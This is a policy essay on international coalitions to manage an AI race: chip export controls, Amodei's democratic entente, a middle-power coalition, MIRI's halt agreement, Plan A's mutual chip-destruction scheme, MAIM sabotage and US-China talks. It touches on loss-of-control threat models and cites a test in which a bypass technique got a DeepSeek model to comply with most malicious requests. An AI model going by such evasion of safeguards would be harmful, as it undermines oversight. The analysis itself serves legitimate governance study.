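In the first row, the defector starts behind, but a year after speeding up it would be more than eight years of ordinary progress ahead, mainly because the coalition chose not to use a capability it already had. Even a coalition working at five times the ordinary speed loses its lead within six months.

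The table assumes the defector has enough compute to match the coalition's best possible speed. If a chip shortage limited the defector to four times the ordinary speed, a coalition working at five times the ordinary speed would keep pulling ahead. However, Drexler's point about better algorithms applies here too, because they reduce the compute a defector needs. Theft would help the defector even more. If it copied the coalition's system on the first day, it could start automated research immediately and would have no gap to close.

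Faster research takes time to turn into power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the greatest acceleration in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A defector might make years of progress in software within months but still have to build factories, test weapons and find energy. This would give the coalition time to respond, unless the defector could do enough harm through computer networks alone.

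Ammann counts on secure computers and well-informed people to prevent a decisive lead. If research speeds up tenfold, people may have too little time to secure their computers or understand what a rival has built.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the most advanced AI. Wider access makes it harder for one actor, including the coalition's own leader, to dominate the rest. It also gives more actors the means to defect, so the coalition would need to monitor how they use that access.

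The coalition would also have to make decisions much faster. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded at ten times its actual speed, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. A coalition would need several governments or companies to agree on such a decision, while a defector could make it alone.

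## Coalitions that leave a rival power out

A coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips can limit how fast a defector develops AI. Two plans rely on this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to use their control of chips to stay ahead of China. Researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, want other countries to stop both the United States and China from building superintelligence.

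### The entente of democracies

Amodei proposed an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the passage reproduced in Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars*, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to give up the contest than to fight a stronger opponent.

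The version in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) puts more emphasis on safety. Members would still share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, but they would also coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. At home, Amodei wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models, and he wants governments to be able to block their release. He no longer lists scaling quickly among the coalition's goals, though he still wants it to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II marines.

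Any country that meets the coalition's standards could join, but one standard is to reject AI-powered repression. A government that relies on surveillance to stay in power may see that as a demand to give up power, the opposite of the guaranteed autonomy that the Intelligence Rising facilitators favoured. Amodei promises members full authority over their own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with this condition. His offer is therefore least attractive to the government the coalition most needs to win over.

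### What a lead in chips is worth

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers also use foreign chips, so they have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. Another study it cites estimates that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic puts the current American lead at several months or more, and thinks that tighter controls and measures against copying could extend it to between 12 and 24 months.

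In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from early 2025, Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls to about a quarter of its previous level each year. At that rate, a rival with a quarter of the coalition's compute could match the coalition's present system in about a year. If the rival's compute also doubled every year, it would need only about eight months.

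| Coalition's compute relative to the rival's | Coalition's share of their combined compute | Lead if the rival's compute stays constant | Lead if the rival's compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 67% | 6 months | 4 months |
| 4 times | 80% | 12 months | 8 months |
| 8 times | 89% | 18 months | 12 months |
| 11 times | 92% | 21 months | 14 months |
| 16 times | 94% | 24 months | 16 months |
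| 64 times | 98% | 36 months | 24 months |

Anthropic's figures are consistent with each other on these assumptions, since 11 times the compute gives a lead of 14 to 21 months. But a coalition with two thirds of the compute is only a few months ahead. It needs 80 to 89 per cent of the compute for a one-year lead, and 94 to 98 per cent for a two-year lead.

The table assumes both sides benefit equally from better algorithms, but Anthropic argues that more compute lets a developer run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner. If the rival's costs only halved each year, an 11-fold advantage would give the leader a lead of about three and a half years. That lead would be shorter if the rival copied the leader's models.

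When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost in January 2025, some people concluded that chip controls had failed. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, replied that the controls had become more important, because a developer with more chips can still build a better model however cheap training becomes. His argument supports the claim that chips matter, but his exact figures deserve some caution because the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

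### Leaks, reversals and allies

American policy has been less steady than the entente requires. In 2023 the Biden administration extended its restrictions on top AI chips beyond China to several other countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A rule of January 2025 then sorted countries into three tiers, with most developed countries at the top and countries such as China and Russia at the bottom. Countries in the middle tier could get large numbers of chips if the companies hosting the chips gave security guarantees. Amodei supported the rule, which came close to putting his entente into law. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. That year the administration also required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

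The controls that remained in May 2026 had large gaps. Anthropic reports that prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In the table's third column, the coalition's lead shrinks by six months each time the rival doubles its compute by such means. In June, Amodei supported two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls.

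Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, is the nearest thing to an entente today. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to the Jerusalem Post, it aims to reduce members' reliance on adversaries through joint projects and export controls. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would stifle AI progress worldwide.

Brookings gives two reasons for members to be wary. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they couldn't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters couldn't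 establish whether the department would send it. Together, these episodes suggest that the United States may demand exclusivity from its partners without guaranteeing them access.

### If the winner loses control

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thinks the entente is a mistake even if it works. He calls the race to artificial general intelligence a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because developers are closer to building such a system than to controlling it, and everyone, including the winner, would lose heavily if anyone finished. He proposes "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable systems that do specific jobs. The United States and China would each adopt safety standards out of self-interest, and hold back general AI until its developers could give quantitative guarantees of safety. They could then press other countries to do the same.

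Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions motivating a race are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then a race would raise the risk of a great-power war, a loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

Amodei accepts that developers could lose control of AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said it is hard to imagine two rivals slowing down much when the technology has so much economic and military value. He thought a narrow agreement on loss of control might be possible, especially if strong evidence showed the danger was imminent.

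Anthropic adds that a close race makes companies release models sooner and governments reluctant to regulate, so a comfortable lead allows more caution. It also doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is evidence about misuse, but only weak evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

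A lead improves safety only if the coalition uses it to pause and work on controlling its AI. If that work takes an extra year, a coalition that is 21 months ahead can pause for the year and still be nine months ahead. If the work takes three years, the rival overtakes the coalition during the pause. The leading American companies also race each other, and a lead over China gives none of them a reason to wait. Amodei's domestic rules would have to make them wait, by blocking any model that its developer can't show to be safe.

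A reader of Tegmark's post suggested that the two sides mainly disagree about whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose loss of control scores −100 and permanent authoritarian rule scores −50. If racing prevents authoritarian rule but carries a 25 per cent risk of losing control, its expected score is −25. If holding back carries no risk of losing control but a 60 per cent risk of authoritarian rule, its expected score is −30, so racing is slightly better. Racing becomes worse once its risk of losing control exceeds 30 per cent. If China would stop too, holding back scores 0 and racing is a mistake at any level of risk. The argument therefore depends as much on China's response as on how hard AI is to control.

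### How a rival responds to exclusion

Tegmark expects the entente to make China race too, with both sides cutting corners. Amodei conceded in 2025 that export controls might be stimulating China's chip industry. He put Nvidia about four years ahead of Huawei and expected Huawei to need ten or twenty years to catch up, by which time the contest for dominance in AI would be over. Anthropic also points out that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls began.

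These are reasonable answers to the worry that China will make its own chips, but exclusion could also lead China to take more risks with the chips it has, or to attack. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper from the Conjecture group, predicts, as Drexler does, that a side may strike first if it believes it is losing, especially if the leader's progress is highly visible or predictable.

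Suppose a strike has a 30 per cent chance of restoring parity, worth 50 to the laggard, and otherwise leads to a ruinous war, worth −100. Its expected value is 15 − 70 = −55. The laggard's government will therefore strike if it expects domination, worth −100, but not if it expects a secure second place, worth −20. So the entente's offer of benefits must deter attack as well as attract new members. The laggard must believe the offer before the coalition's lead becomes decisive, because after that nobody could make the coalition keep its word.

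### A coalition of middle powers

The same paper is pessimistic about countries other than the two superpowers. They can't win or stop the race alone, so many may make what it calls the "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. Even if their patron wins, avoids war and keeps control of its AI, they will have no recourse against anything it does to them.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers form a coalition against both superpowers' programmes. Members would agree to a verified halt, ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country did dangerous research outside the agreement, members would escalate penalties from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases,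 members could treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would set each limit and its penalty in advance, and all members would act together. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Its designers hope more countries would then join to avoid the trade restrictions, until either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining too.

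The EU, Japan and South Korea together have more than a fifth of world output but less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or many smaller countries to meet the population condition. Neither condition requires members to make anything AI developers need, so a coalition could qualify without Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, and have little to withhold from defectors.

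### What the middle powers could withhold

With the right members, the coalition would have a strong position in chips. According to Brookings, American technology depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for optics, wafers, memory, lithography machines (which print circuits on silicon) and other production equipment. When asked what could halt AI progress, Amodei put an interruption in the chip supply first, and his example was a conflict over the territory where chips are made.

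A chip needs every one of these inputs, so controlling a single step is enough if the coalition holds nearly all of it and nobody else can replace it soon. Suppose AI developers use a fifth of the output of the world's most advanced chip factories and can outbid everyone else. If the coalition withholds 70 per cent of the factories' total output, the remaining 30 per cent still covers the developers' needs. They run short only when the coalition withholds more than 80 per cent.

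Even a complete embargo leaves the chips already in data centres running. Suppose a dangerous system needs 64 times today's effective compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a quarter each year and the stock of chips doubles, a superpower reaches that level in two years. If the embargo freezes the stock, it takes three. The extra year could be valuable, but the superpower could also use it to start replacing the missing suppliers.

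The coalition could threaten to cut off other trade. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) counts 67 goods for which the United States gets more than 80 per cent of its imports from the EU, and 41 for which China does. They include insulin, ingredients for medicines and specialised machinery. But a country that imports a product mainly from Europe may also make plenty of it at home. Cutting off medicines would hurt patients long before it stopped an AI laboratory, so a superpower might doubt that European governments would do it.

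Access to members' markets gives the coalition less leverage. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, while the EU's plan for up to seven large AI computing centres amounts to about €30 billion. Losing foreign customers would make it harder for the American companies to finance their spending, but members would also lose services they couldn't quickly replace.

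### Holding the members together

Middle powers, in turn, depend on the United States. Japan's Noetra project, for example, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings says Washington might respond even to a cautious effort by middle powers by restricting chips or cloud services, threatening tariffs, or using its security ties to discourage members. US export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Brookings therefore advises middle powers against using their position in the supply chain as leverage.

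A superpower can concentrate its retaliation on one member. Suppose ten members each gain 2 points from the coalition and the superpower can inflict 10 points of harm. If it spreads the harm evenly, each member is still 1 point ahead and stays. If it directs all the harm at one member, that member is down 8 points and leaves unless the other nine pay it about 0.9 each. Those nine would still be about 1.1 points ahead, but they would have to agree on the payments before the pressure began. The proposal recommends that members act in unison, but that alone doesn't spread the damage among them.

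A superpower can also offer rewards. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and investment. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends a similar bargain to other middle powers, because the United States needs their help to beat China. Each country that accepts such a bargain leaves the others with less to withhold from the superpower.

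The proposal acknowledges that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close. If the superpower values winning at 100 and its losses from isolation at 30, it continues whenever its chance of winning is above 30 per cent. Isolation would therefore stop a project with a 10 per cent chance of success, but not the same project once its chance had risen to 50 per cent. The remaining option is force, which is dangerous for middle powers to threaten against a nuclear-armed state.

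### How much of which resource

The entente needs a large share of the world's compute. For a lead of one to two years, it needs roughly 80 to 98 per cent of the compute that it and its rival have between them. The middle powers need almost complete control of at least one irreplaceable step in making chips. Meeting the 20 per cent thresholds would bring their agreement into force, but would not in itself give them that control.

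The middle powers also need exclusion to last longer than an entente does. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling to a quarter each year, an outsider with one hundredth of the leader's compute is only 3.3 years behind. That may be enough for an entente that uses the time well. But to keep an outsider below a fixed level of capability, a coalition would have to cut the outsider's compute each year to a quarter of the previous year's level, leaving one sixty-fourth of the original amount after three years. The coalition would have to deal with existing chips as well as new ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wants a halt, accordingly argues that a partial coalition can work if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

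Both plans depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If these countries side with the United States, the entente can deny China most advanced chips, but the middle powers lose their best means of restraining the United States. If they withhold supplies from both superpowers, the entente loses the source of its lead.

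## A US-China agreement enforced on everyone else

Amodei's entente excludes China and the middle powers' plan excludes both superpowers, so each coalition would have to restrain an opponent that can retaliate forcefully. A coalition led by the United States and China would include the two strongest potential defectors. Two groups have worked out how such a coalition could bind itself and everyone else. MIRI's plan would stop all progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The plan from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would let AI improve slowly and in public view until about 2040.

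### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with influence over AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years, so the two could ignore outsiders during a short pause. But the halt is meant to allow enough time to solve alignment, which may take decades, so everyone else would have to stop too.

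The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could train freely up to 10^22 operations, would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not go above 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so a developer could not legally train it again, although people could keep using it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

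To monitor large training runs, the coalition would ban anyone from holding more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other AI chips, outside a monitored data centre. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them reach 10^22 operations in two weeks but need four years to reach 10^24. Someone with 16 chips could therefore carry out a training run that requires approval without being noticed, but would struggle to carry out one large enough to be banned.

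Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Factories would report new chips. Inspectors would then have continuous access to the data centres, at least at first, because the technology for remotely checking what a chip is doing is still at an early stage.

### Why the halt covers research as well as chips

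Better algorithms would weaken a limit on chips, just as they would weaken an embargo. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to train a given model falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that would take 16 chips four years to train today would take them less than two months after three years. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to 5 after one year and to less than one after three. A breakthrough could weaken the limit much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

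The agreement would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes verification harder, but permit narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs use only approved methods.

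These checks should work much better against large programmes than small ones. If each participant has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 99 per cent chance of exposure within the year, while one with 20 people has an 18 per cent chance. A small team with a good idea also uses little electricity and few chips, so the research ban is hardest to enforce against the teams whose breakthroughs would most weaken the chip limit.

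### Countries that stay outside

The coalition would first deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them. It could then add sanctions and visa bans. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could disrupt the project by other means. Members would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to join.

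The United States and China could plausibly enforce an agreement on everyone else, because an outsider penalized by one could no longer turn to the other. In Nordhaus's climate club, the penalty was too weak when members asked for deep cuts, but few governments could bear losing trade with both the United States and China. Both would have to impose the penalty, because if either protected an ally or a useful supplier, the outsider could trade through its protector.

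Penalties can also come too late. On the same assumption about speed, a country that already had 10,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in just over two days, before an export ban had any effect. The coalition therefore has to find and monitor outsiders' chips before a crisis starts, except in countries that don't have many.

No higher authority can enforce the agreement on the US and China themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification can expose a secret violation but can't prevent an open one. They also say leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of someone else's covert project and abandoning the agreement in order to build superintelligence first.

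### Plan A

The second design is meant to deal with an open violation by one of the leaders. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a course of action for governments called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under Plan A, developers keep adding chips while governments try to slow algorithmic progress. Companies must reveal how they train their models, so that researchers and regulators in other countries can spot dangerous work. Each government regulates its own companies, and an international Consortium steers the overall direction.

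Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* how the two governments would find the chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The governments would move these to licensed sites, where each side's auditors could inspect the other's chips. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, so a deal signed tomorrow would start with weaker checks.

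### What the missing chips could do

If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 per cent is 300,000. The table shows how long projects of different sizes would take, at the same speed per chip as before, to reach MIRI's limit and to complete a much larger run of 10^27 operations, taken here as frontier scale.

| Chips in the project | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
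|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 30,000 | 19 hours | 2 years |
| 300,000 | 2 hours | 11 weeks |
| 660,000 | 51 minutes | 5 weeks |

One defector probably wouldn't control all the missing chips. Putting 300,000 of them in one place would be as conspicuous as the large data centres that investigators find first, and a project with a tenth of that number would need two years to complete the largest training run.

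The 1.5 per cent figure could be too low, however. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Customer records don't reliably show who has these chips, because the recorded buyer isn't the user. Beijing might know where many of them are, but Washington would have to rely on Beijing to declare them.

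The same hidden chips would undermine a halt more than they would undermine Plan A. Under MIRI's agreement, everyone else limits runs to 10^24 operations, so a hidden run of 10^27 would put the defector far ahead of all lawful developers. Under Plan A, lawful developers have about 65 times as many chips as the hidden project and keep adding more, so the defector would normally trail them, though it could learn from the methods they publish.

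That changes if someone discovers a far more efficient algorithm. Readers discussing the plan on LessWrong disagreed about what to do then. One wanted to restrict the spread of AI research and have American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know the algorithm and could secretly run superintelligent systems on their own hidden chips. The agreement would survive only if each government thought these systems too dangerous to run, even if the other might run them.

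### Why declared chips can tempt a defector

A government that expels the inspectors can use its declared chips as well as any hidden ones. If it has 10 million chips in declared data centres and puts a tenth of them on a forbidden training run, it reaches 10^27 operations in 23 days. Even if verification detected the breach immediately, the other government would have only about three weeks to respond.

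Each side can foresee this, so each has a reason to break the agreement before its rival does. Suppose a government values continued cooperation at 10, breaking out first at 6 and having its rival break out first at −10. If it thinks the rival will break out with probability *q*, keeping the agreement is worth 10 − 20*q*. Once *q* exceeds 20 per cent, it does better to break out first. Inspectors can confirm that the rival is complying now, but they can't predict whether its leaders will decide to break out later.

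Plan A increases this danger by letting the stock of chips grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed, AI systems could use the accumulated chips to improve their own software extremely fast. According to the essay, this may be a minor drawback for someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain without a deal, but it is a major one for someone who expects a shortage of chips to keep progress manageable.

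How reliable the deal has to be depends on the risk of extinction without one. Suppose that risk is 10 per cent, and that a deal lowers it to 2 per cent if it lasts but raises it to 50 per cent if it collapses. Plan A is then safer than no deal only if its chance of collapse is below about 17 per cent. If the risk without a deal is instead 90 per cent, and a collapsed deal raises it to 95 per cent while a lasting one still lowers it to 2 per cent, Plan A is safer as long as its chance of collapse is below about 95 per cent.

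Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada and accept the same vulnerability. If either government broke the deal, the other could disable or destroy the violator's chips, but would expect to lose its own in return.

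In the example above, suppose a breakout now leaves both sides at −5, whoever starts it. If the rival breaks out with probability *q*, keeping the agreement is worth 10 − 15*q*, which is better than −5 unless the rival is certain to break out. A government then has no reason to go first, whether out of greed or fear. This holds only if each government believes that the other can destroy the chips quickly and would do it.

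### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

If AI chips need regular permission to run, one side can respond faster to a breach by the other, because it only has to stop sending the permission messages. Engineers could also seal a secure processor in the same casing as the AI chip. The processor would check each job against the agreed rules and block forbidden training runs, and both governments would have to approve any change to the rules. This would prevent a breach instead of reporting it, so neither government would have to decide in a hurry whether to retaliate.

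Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant controls inside chips, because finer control would permit more safe uses with fewer inspections. They warn against relying on these controls yet. Existing chips would need modification, and owners could refuse to update the software on chips whose location is unknown, so the coalition still has to find the chips first.

A government that has the chips could also try to break the lock. A breakable lock would still be useful if breaking it took long enough. If each lock took an hour to break, 1,000 technicians working in continuous shifts could free 300,000 chips in under two weeks. If each took a week of continuous work, they would need almost six years, which would give inspectors plenty of time to notice. A flaw that let one command unlock every chip would remove this protection.

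### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think rival states could deter each other without an agreement. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each state would sabotage any rival AI project that threatened its security. A government that expected sabotage would see little to gain from racing. The proposal's supporters would combine this threat with measures to keep AI from dangerous groups and efforts to stay competitive, including relying less on Taiwan for chips.

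The threat of sabotage deters a government only to the extent that the sabotage is likely to work. If a government splits its project among three sites that could each finish it alone, a rival with an independent 80 per cent chance of disabling each site has only a 51 per cent chance of stopping the project. Even if all three sites were disabled, copies of the model could survive. A government could also move its data centres underground or improve their security, but its rival might see this as preparation for a breakout.

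Sabotage can also provoke sabotage in return, as in Root's model. Plan A is meant to keep the threat while reducing the risk of war. Both governments would agree beforehand on which targets each may destroy, all of them outside both countries' territory.

### Who decides that the deal has been broken

Mutual destruction of compute and MAIM both require someone to judge when an AI project has become dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are in the air and each side knows that the other can see them. With AI, experts would have to judge whether a project is dangerous, and they often disagree.

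Even rare mistakes would matter over the length of the deal. If the chance of a false alarm that destroys the chips is 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over 14 years is about 25 per cent.

The essay points out that a government might also use the switch for reasons unrelated to safety, if its economy relied less on AI chips than its rival's did. Suppose the American economy is worth 100 and the Chinese economy 80, and that losing the chips would shrink them by 30 and 10 per cent respectively. The United States would fall to 70 and China to 72. Both would be poorer, but a Chinese government that cared mainly about being ahead would have gained.

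The two countries would need a way to settle disputes long before that point, and the essay's main criticism of Plan A is that it doesn't provide one. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. American regulators consider the work dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. A government deciding whether to sign would have no way to predict how the next dispute would end.

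Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks openness about research combined with mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present race. That may be true once the system exists, but it would still be hard to adopt, because each government would have to give its main rival the power to cripple its economy in exchange for protection from a danger it may consider speculative.

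China might also doubt that it needs a deal. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation, drones and industrial robots. Kokotajlo accepts that Chinese confidence would give China less reason to sign, but thinks it would give the United States more. The plan needs both governments to be worried at the same time, but news that alarms one may reassure the other.

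### Taiwan, Canada and Mongolia

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats other countries as details. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU could use their leverage to demand security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits before cooperating. Friedman also criticises the plan for using Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, as if they had no interests of their own.

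The hosts make military sense because Mongolia borders China and Canada borders the United States, so each superpower could easily reach its rival's data centres. The hosts would have to accept having targets for a foreign attack on their land, but they would gain leverage, since either could threaten to seize the equipment or cut off its electricity during a dispute.

Taiwan is harder to accommodate because its own future is at issue between the two leaders. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed Taiwan in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It says Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. If China demanded concessions over Taiwan as a condition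 of an AI agreement, Taiwan would have a strong reason to obstruct the agreement.

### The power to watch and switch off

An authority able to check every large use of AI could also abuse that ability. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would have physical access to the data centres through which nearly all business, engineering and politics might eventually pass. Plan A reserves some chips for services that keep no record of what people ask, but caps them at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, a millionth of the 100 billion cap for services without that privacy. The plan also bans new advanced models that people could download and run privately.

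In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers that Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips, such as the H100, which costs about $40,000. Nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. This addresses the fear that governments would control personal computers, but not the essay's concern about access to what people type into AI services.

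Kokotajlo argues that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, in which fewer companies and countries have the best AI and the public knows less about how they train it. He adds that Plan A would still work without the ban on downloadable models and with far more private use. Another reader doubted that governments would choose the private version. The two governments could agree to drop the privacy rules, and neither would have a reason to punish the other for it. Their citizens have no leverage over them comparable to the mutual vulnerability that protects each government from the other.

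MIRI's draft agreement has a similar problem, since it would have governments track researchers and concentrate AI chips in monitored sites. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers, but they consider that risk smaller than the risk of letting a handful of people control the first superintelligence. As safeguards, they suggest keeping the legal authority narrow and sharing control.

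### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to much less than either design requires. Attendees at talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

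In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report incidents. The governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share.

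On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of their content or timing.

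Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance.

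Checking that promise could be harder than counting chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, because inspection would expose military secrets. He argues that research now could make verification cheaper and less intrusive. That research would help an eventual agreement even while the leaders disagree about its terms.

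The contest over chips continues. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast, made before the new rules, that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Any inspection system would therefore have to cover the countries that host those data centres.

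In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent insisted that the military understanding would survive the competition. He also called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. MIRI's agreement would require the United States to give up that lead, and Plan A would require it to let China switch off its chips.

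## The AI companies' attempt to slow down together in 2026

MIRI's agreement and Plan A are only proposals. In 2026 the leading American AI companies tried something smaller, which they called pacing. This meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed some of their own work and asked for limits that would bind everyone, but the companies had not agreed on any limit.

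### From a promise to pause to a request for brakes

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy required it to halt a model's training once the model crossed a set level of capability, unless it was sure the model was safe. Anthropic then dropped this pledge. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only while it had a significant lead over its rivals.

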